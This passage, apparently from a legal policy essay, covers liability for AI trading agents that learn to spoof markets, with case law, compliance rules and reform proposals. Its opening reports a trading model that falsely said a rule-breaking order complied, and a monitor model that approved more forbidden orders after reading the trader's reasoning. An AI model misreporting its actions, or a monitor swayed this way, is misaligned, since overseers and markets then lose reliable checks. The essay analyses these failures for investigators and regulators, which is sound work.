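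An agent's reasoning can also be wrong without concealing anything. Luo and colleagues describe a model trading under a rule that banned trades more than 10% away from the previous day's price. The model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. Because it had written down the fact that made the order unlawful, this looks more like a failure to apply the rule than an attempt to hide something. An investigator who had only the final statement would find it hard to tell such a mistake from a lie.

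Plausible reasoning may also mislead whoever reads it. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to check another model's orders, it approved more of the forbidden ones if it could also read that model's reasons for them. Telling it explicitly to check the rules reduced this error. An investigator should therefore study the orders before reading the reasoning.

A model's written reasoning deserves more weight when it is incriminating than when it is innocent. If a model writes that it will display a large bid to make demand look strong and then cancel it, and it does so, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A stated aim of buying 200 contracts at a low price fits honest trading, but the model could have written the same thing whatever led to the bid. Reasoning written before the order is also better evidence than an explanation written later, when the model had data on the trade's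 outcome.

In either case, an investigator can test whether the reasoning affected the order. She can restart the model just before it placed the bid, replace the sentence about making demand look strong with one about buying cheaply, and see whether it still places and then cancels the bid. If nothing changes, the original sentence was probably not the reason for the order. She can also test the innocent explanation by offering the model 200 contracts at the price it bid.

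## Who answers for an algorithm's trades, and rules that do not depend on intent

A replay test may show that a learned agent placed large bids only to move the price. An authority still has to connect those bids to a person or a firm, because no court can fine or imprison software. If the offence requires intent, the authority may be unable to make that connection, since everyone involved may have wanted only profit. It can then look for someone who found out what the agent was doing and let it continue, or penalise the firm for poor controls instead of for manipulation.

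### Whose state of mind counts

Several people in a trading firm may each know part of what an agent does:

| Person | Likely to know | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The reward, the permitted actions and the training results | How the agent trades after launch |
| Trader who runs it | Its daily orders and profits | Why it places a particular order |
| Supervisor | Alerts, limits and summary reports | What the individual orders look like |

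Under US law, a company is generally liable for an offence that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Commodity Exchange Act has its own version of this rule, which treats the acts of a firm's employees and agents as the firm's acts. But software does not count as an employee or a legal agent, so if no employee intended to cancel the bids, there is no intent to attribute to the firm.

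Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. If a developer knows that an agent's profit depends on its large bids, and a risk officer knows that the agent cancels those bids whenever somebody is about to trade with them, together they know enough to recognise spoofing. But they have no plan to spoof, and US courts have been much more reluctant to infer a company's intent by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees than to combine their knowledge of facts.

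English criminal law traditionally treated a company as having a guilty mind only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had one (*Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, 1971). This protected large firms whose directors were far from the trading desk. Since December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act has also made a company liable when a senior manager, acting within their authority, commits one of a list of economic crimes, which includes creating a misleading impression of a market. A company can now be liable through the actions of more people, but one of them must still have the required state of mind.

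UK civil law is more flexible. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that the purpose of a rule determines whose knowledge counts as the company's. Two investment managers had secretly bought a large stake in a New Zealand company, and their employer had breached disclosure law even though its board knew nothing about the purchase. In the Da Vinci case, the High Court similarly treated the traders' behaviour as the company's. An agent that nobody understands remains a problem, because a court may need to know whether its orders were genuine, and attributing them to the firm does not establish that.

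### Quoine: looking to the programmer

A Singapore case comes closest to deciding whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a market maker that used it. On 19 April 2017, after an error in updating its systems, Quoine's quoting program stopped placing orders, leaving very few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software flagged some customers who had borrowed to trade as no longer having enough collateral, and it bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available. That was B2C2's price of about ten bitcoins for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.

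B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written that price into the software before the crisis, as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

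In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held by four to one that the knowledge that counted was that of the programmer, Boonen. The programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so they did only what their programmers had set them up to do. The majority asked whether Boonen had known that nobody would accept such an offer except by mistake and had meant to take advantage of that, and found that he had not. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

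The majority's approach gives a sensible result for Coscia's software because he had decided in advance how the program would respond to each event. It works poorly for a learned agent because the developer has no practical way of knowing beforehand how the agent will respond. This is true even of a neural network that has stopped learning, which can be as deterministic as B2C2's program. The majority's reasoning therefore seems to depend less on determinism than on a programmer's ability to foresee what the program will do.

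If a court looked only at the intent of a learned agent's developer, it would often find an honest wish for profit and stop there. Under Lord Mance's approach, the court would instead ask what a competent person would conclude from the trades themselves. That is harder to do for manipulation, because a cancelled bid for 200 contracts looks like thousands of honest ones, while the price in *Quoine* was obviously wrong at 250 times too high. *Quoine* is also a contract case, and its court's decisions do not bind US or UK judges, so it is at most a guide to how they might reason about manipulation.

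The majority considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. The period after the code is written may matter more for an agent whose behaviour is learned.

### The operator who leaves it running

Suppose a firm launches an agent on Monday. On Wednesday the trader in charge sees on a chart that the agent has displayed 310 large bids and cancelled 300 of them within 0.2 seconds of selling a few contracts. She leaves it running. She made that decision knowing about the pattern, so she can no longer say that the bids it places on Thursday surprised her.

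That may still not amount to spoofing under US law. She knows that the agent will cancel nearly all its bids, but an honest market maker knows the same about its own bids. The prosecutor would need evidence that she understood the bids were not meant to trade. She might have watched the agent withdraw its bids whenever a seller approached, or read a developer's note explaining that the large bids helped the small offers to fill.

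The trader's choice between versions of the algorithm could be better evidence of her intent. In Byrd's experiment with a simulated market, the agents he steered away from spoofing earned about a third as much as the one he left alone. If a developer offered the trader a similar restricted version, and she rejected it because she wanted the profit from displaying false bids, she would have chosen the spoofing. If she rejected it because it also stopped the agent from quoting honestly, the inference that she chose the spoofing would be much weaker.

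Avoiding the information does not necessarily protect her. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Courts then treat them as if they knew it. A trader who turned off the agent's cancellation log after a colleague warned her about spoofing might meet that test, but one who never looked at the log would not, because carelessness is not enough. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, so a prosecutor who has to prove that she meant to cancel the bids would need more evidence.

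Delay can also be innocent. The agent may hold a large position when the trader notices the pattern, and switching it off immediately could leave the firm exposed to losses. But she could stop it from placing new large orders while it sells what it holds. An investigator should find out when she first saw the pattern, what she asked the developers, and whether she restricted the agent while she waited for an answer.

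The Thakkar prosecution shows how hard it can be to prove what someone knew about software that another person was using. An operator has a weaker defense than Thakkar did, because she can see the orders and stop them.

### Private suits over brokers' algorithms

Some US investors and companies have tried to hold brokers responsible for spoofing by algorithms without identifying any individual who planned it. They sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, for which recklessness can be enough. Recklessness is easier to allege against an algorithm's owner than an intent to cancel orders.

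Harrington Global Opportunity Fund, a Bermuda hedge fund, sold more than eight million shares in the drug company Concordia in 2016, while the price fell from $28.03 to $3.13. It sued several banks' brokerage arms, alleging about 100,000 spoofing events in Canada and 49,000 in the US. It said the brokers had designed algorithms that deliberately or recklessly placed sell orders never meant to be executed.

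The brokers asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because Harrington had not shown who placed the orders and some of the trading was for customers. Judge Schofield, in *Opinion and Order*, refused in 2022 to dismiss the spoofing claims. It was enough at that stage to allege that the brokers had designed and operated the algorithms, whoever's money was at stake. To decide whether Harrington had adequately alleged a guilty state of mind, she took four indicators from earlier cases, including those against Coscia and Oystacher:

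- The orders lasted only milliseconds.
- The large orders disappeared when they partly filled, or when the small ones filled completely.
- The large orders sat behind other traders' orders.
- The large orders were far bigger than the genuine orders on the other side.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the factual allegations are true. In this kind of case, the inference of guilt must be at least as compelling as any innocent one, so a tie favours the investor. Schofield did not decide that the brokers had spoofed. The four indicators would not distinguish a spoofer from a cautious market maker that also cancels after a partial fill.

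The way lawyers find the episodes also calls for care. *Protecting Market Participants From Manipulative Trading*, by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that brings these cases, describes searching trading data for patterns that courts have associated with spoofing. This raises the same selection problem as the CFTC's case against Oystacher, so a count of 100,000 means little without knowing how many similar orders the search left out.

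Harrington has since dropped its claims against TD Bank's brokers, according to Law360's *Harrington Global Opportunity Fund, Limited v. BofA Securities, Inc., et al*. In May 2026 Law360 reported that the court had excluded Harrington's damages expert, and that units of Bank of America and the Canadian bank CIBC were trying to end the case. Law360 described the claim as spoofing by the banks' clients. If clients chose the orders, Harrington would have to show what the banks knew or recklessly ignored about those orders, which is harder than showing that the banks designed a spoofing program.

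The biotechnology company Northwest Biotherapeutics sued Canaccord Genuity, Citadel Securities, Virtu and four other brokers over 2,849 alleged spoofing episodes between December 2017 and August 2022, which it said had depressed the price at which it sold its own shares. According to Magistrate Judge Stein's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the court rejected the brokers' argument about state of mind but dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in February 2024 because Northwest had not adequately explained how the spoofing caused its losses.

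An earlier appeals court ruling had held that a trade later on the same day as a spoof is not enough, unless the investor gives some reason to think that the effect on the price lasted. Northwest responded by explaining how it had priced some of its shares. In sales to its lenders, for example, the formula was:

sale price = 85% × average of the five lowest closing prices in the previous 20 trading days

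Suppose spoofing just before the close lowered one of those five prices by two cents, and those five days would have been the lowest anyway. The average would fall by 0.4 cents and the sale price by 0.34 cents, or $3,400 on a million shares. A spoof lasting a few seconds could therefore affect the price of a sale weeks later.

In March 2025 the court allowed Northwest to pursue claims for only some of its losses (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Securities, Virtu Must Face Biotech Stock Spoof Suit*, 2025). By 1 May 2026 Canaccord was seeking to settle, and six other brokers remained in the case (Bloomberg Law, *Northwest Bio Settles With Canaccord in Stock Manipulation Suit*, 2026).

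A third company, Quantum BioPharma (2026), alleges that CIBC and RBC's brokers, or their customers, spoofed its shares between January 2020 and August 2024. Perera (2026) reports in *BioPharma Spoofing Suit Against Canadian Banks Proceeds* that a New York judge also let most of this suit continue in March 2026, finding it plausible that the banks had acted recklessly.

None of these rulings followed a trial, and none concerned software that had learned to spoof. But they suggest how someone might sue the owner of a learned agent that trades shares. The claimant would argue that the owner knew such agents could learn to spoof and launched one without checking. The claimant would still have to show that the orders were manipulative and that they caused a loss. Investors have had more trouble in court showing that orders caused a loss than showing the owner's state of mind.

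### Duties that need no intent

A regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by enforcing rules about how firms test and supervise their software. In the EU, the main rules are in Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which the UK kept after Brexit. They apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the firm's duties follow the life of the program:

1. Before launch, the firm must test the algorithm, and a designated person must authorise its use.
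2. While it trades, the firm must monitor it in real time and be able to cancel all its orders at once, using what traders call a kill switch.
3. The firm must run automated surveillance of its own orders for signs of manipulation.
4. Every year, it must assess and validate its systems and controls.

Article 5(4) requires testing methods that ensure an algorithm does not behave "in an unintended manner". A firm whose agent has spoofed can defend itself against an accusation of deliberate manipulation by saying that nobody meant the agent to spoof, but it then comes close to admitting that its testing was inadequate.

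The US equivalent for shares is the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and must review those controls every year. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. It paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone had intended the orders.

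The rules for futures, where most spoofing cases have arisen, are looser. The CFTC proposed detailed requirements for algorithmic traders in 2015, but in 2020 it withdrew them and adopted general principles that exchanges must follow. It can still penalise registered firms for failing to supervise their staff and accounts, as it did in its first case against Logista.

Many standard controls are poor at stopping spoofing because their designers were worried about accidents and large losses. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, lists several that check orders on their way to the market. Here is how they would treat the bid for 200 contracts at $99.90 in the earlier example:

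| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price | Passes, because the bid is one step below the best bid |
| Maximum order size | Passes if the limit is above 200 |
| Position limit | Passes if the firm counts only filled orders, because the bid rarely fills |
| Loss limit | Passes, because the agent is making money |

A firm therefore also needs controls that examine sequences of orders. FMSB accepts this in a hypothetical case about two firms whose market-making agents use reinforcement learning. It says such an agent might learn that placing and quickly cancelling large orders helps its other orders fill, so the firm needs an independent system to detect prohibited patterns. Like other detectors, that system could produce mostly false alerts.

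Firms do not necessarily comply with these rules. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at ten firms that trade with their own money. It found good practice but also weaknesses at some firms, including in governance, testing and surveillance. These firms specialise in algorithmic trading, so there is little reason to expect better controls at a small fund that has just bought an agent from a supplier.

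If a UK firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the FCA can also take action against the senior manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This gives at least one person a reason to ask how a trading agent makes its money. But a penalty for weak controls carries less stigma than one for manipulation, and a very profitable firm might treat it as a cost of doing business.

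### Proposals to change the test

**Recklessness or negligence.** Congress could extend the US spoofing ban to people who recklessly launch software that spoofs. It is now much harder for a developer to say truthfully that nobody expected a trading agent to learn to spoof, because researchers have produced the behaviour in simulations and both a regulator and an industry body have described it in print.

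Negligence would go further and cover people who should have noticed the danger but did not. US courts sometimes explain it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which someone is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a test costs $200,000 and would cut the chance that a firm launches a spoofing agent from 10% to 2%. If such an agent would do $5 million of damage, the test reduces the expected damage by 8% of that, or $400,000, so a firm that skips it is negligent. The best objection is that nobody knows the real numbers. No study has established how often agents learn to spoof outside a simulator, and a dangerous agent can pass a test in a poor simulator. A court might therefore ask only whether the firm did what other firms do, which would protect every firm from liability even if the usual practice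 was inadequate.

A law could judge orders only by their effects, prohibiting any that mislead the market regardless of the trader's intent. The UK civil test sometimes appears to work this way, but judges have considered whether the trader wanted the order to fill. The best objection to such a law is that a genuine large bid also moves the price, so it could catch honest traders.

The danger to honest market making depends on how often the law reaches the wrong firm. In the previous section's example, the spoofing agent gained $30 on average from each large bid. An honest firm with nothing to sell would also have gained $30, from the 1% chance of a $3,000 bargain. Suppose a case costs a firm $500,000 in penalties and legal fees:

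| One case for every | Expected cost per large bid | Effect on a firm that gains $30 per bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 large bids | $50 | Stops displaying them |
| 50,000 large bids | $10 | Continues |

If liability depended only on effects, both firms would probably face the same odds of punishment, and a penalty high enough to deter the spoofer would also drive out the market maker. Other traders would then find fewer contracts on offer and pay more for large trades. A law that penalized spoofers once in 10,000 bids and honest firms once in 50,000 would deter only the spoofers, but applying it requires telling the two apart. One way is to test whether the agent would let its bids fill.

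The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, a US Senate bill introduced in December 2023, would have made anyone who deploys an AI model responsible for the model's compliance with securities laws. It would also have tripled some penalties for manipulation and fraud involving AI. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without passing it.

A rule like this would prevent a firm from blaming its software or its supplier. But if an offence requires an intent to cancel and the agent has no intent, attributing the agent's acts to its owner would not prove that intent. Legislators would also have to let courts infer the agent's purpose from its behaviour, or create a separate offence with no mental element. The bill dealt with securities laws, so it would not have changed the ban on spoofing in futures.

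Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin proposed a more general approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct, or presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of searching for intentions in the software. Otherwise a company could lower its legal duties by replacing an employee with a program.

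That last argument is persuasive for trading, because a firm might otherwise escape a ban on its traders' conduct by replacing them with an agent. The presumption fits spoofing less well. A market maker's program will foreseeably cancel most of its orders, so a court that presumed an intent to cancel would condemn honest firms too. The objective standard is more promising if it applies to the firm's precautions, such as testing how the agent responds to an approaching seller, instead of to each cancelled order.

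Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) argues that tests of intent stop working when nobody can explain or predict a model's decisions. Bathaee suggests a sliding scale. The ordinary test of intent should apply if people can understand and closely supervise the model. The more opaque and independent the model, the less a claimant should have to prove about its user's state of mind, because relying on such a model may itself be careless.

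Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that self-learning trading agents could learn both to manipulate markets and to collude, and that existing EU liability rules may fail to deter either if the agents are black boxes.

A sliding scale would give firms a reason to keep better records and use models that they can explain. However, opacity doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. Coscia's software was transparent and spoofed hundreds of times a day, while an opaque model that only predicts trading volume could hardly spoof at all. An agent's developers may also be unable to explain any single order but still be able to measure how the agent behaves when someone is about to trade with its bids. The scale should therefore depend on whether the firm could have tested for the behaviour and whether it did.

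### What regulators and the industry said in 2026

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) gives spoofing as an example of what a self-learning algorithm might discover without anyone intending it. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) says that firms remain fully accountable for their systems, however complex. It proposes that every agent able to place or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. If one agent creates another, the new agent would inherit the first agent's regulatory status.

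AFM also wants firms to show that safeguards still work after retraining, since retraining may weaken them. It suggests that firms record each version of a model, its retraining history, any change to its objective and every human intervention. These records would give an investigator much of what a replay test requires. The record of interventions would also help establish when an operator first noticed a problem.

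A sponsor-of-record would make clear whom to pursue, which could help if agents come to trade through several companies. It would not by itself show that the sponsor had committed an offence. AFM describes its study as exploratory and says fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread, so these are proposals for debate and not new rules.

The industry is less convinced that anything needs to change. In February, FMSB reported, based partly on discussions with its members, that AI in trading usually supplies forecasts and other inputs to larger systems that people supervise. It knew of no generative AI making direct trading decisions. It saw no clear need at present for separate AI rules, because existing controls on models and algorithms already apply. Its members had an interest in this conclusion because they would bear the cost of new rules, but they also know more than outsiders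 about what their systems do.

FMSB describes the risks of market-making agents as high but the same in kind as those of other highly automated strategies. This seems right about the possible effects on prices but is less convincing about enforcement, because a learned agent may have no readable rules that could be examined for a purpose. FMSB itself acknowledges in the review that highly autonomous agents would make it difficult to decide how to test a system and whether its controls were reasonable.

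FMSB and AFM agree on more than their conclusions suggest. FMSB would give each agent two named owners, one for its code and one for its use in the business. AFM would similarly give each agent a sponsor. Both doubt that people will be able to explain every decision a complex model makes, and would rely heavily on monitoring what it does. They differ mainly over whether regulators should spell out these duties for AI before agents become common or let firms adapt their existing controls.

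The FCA's position is closer to the industry's. It does not plan to write extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in financial services. Its report was mostly about consumers and financial stability rather than market manipulation, but the committee also asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much senior managers must understand about the AI systems they are responsible for. If a manager's trading agent makes unusually good profits, the answer could determine whether not knowing how it worked is a defence or a failing in itself.
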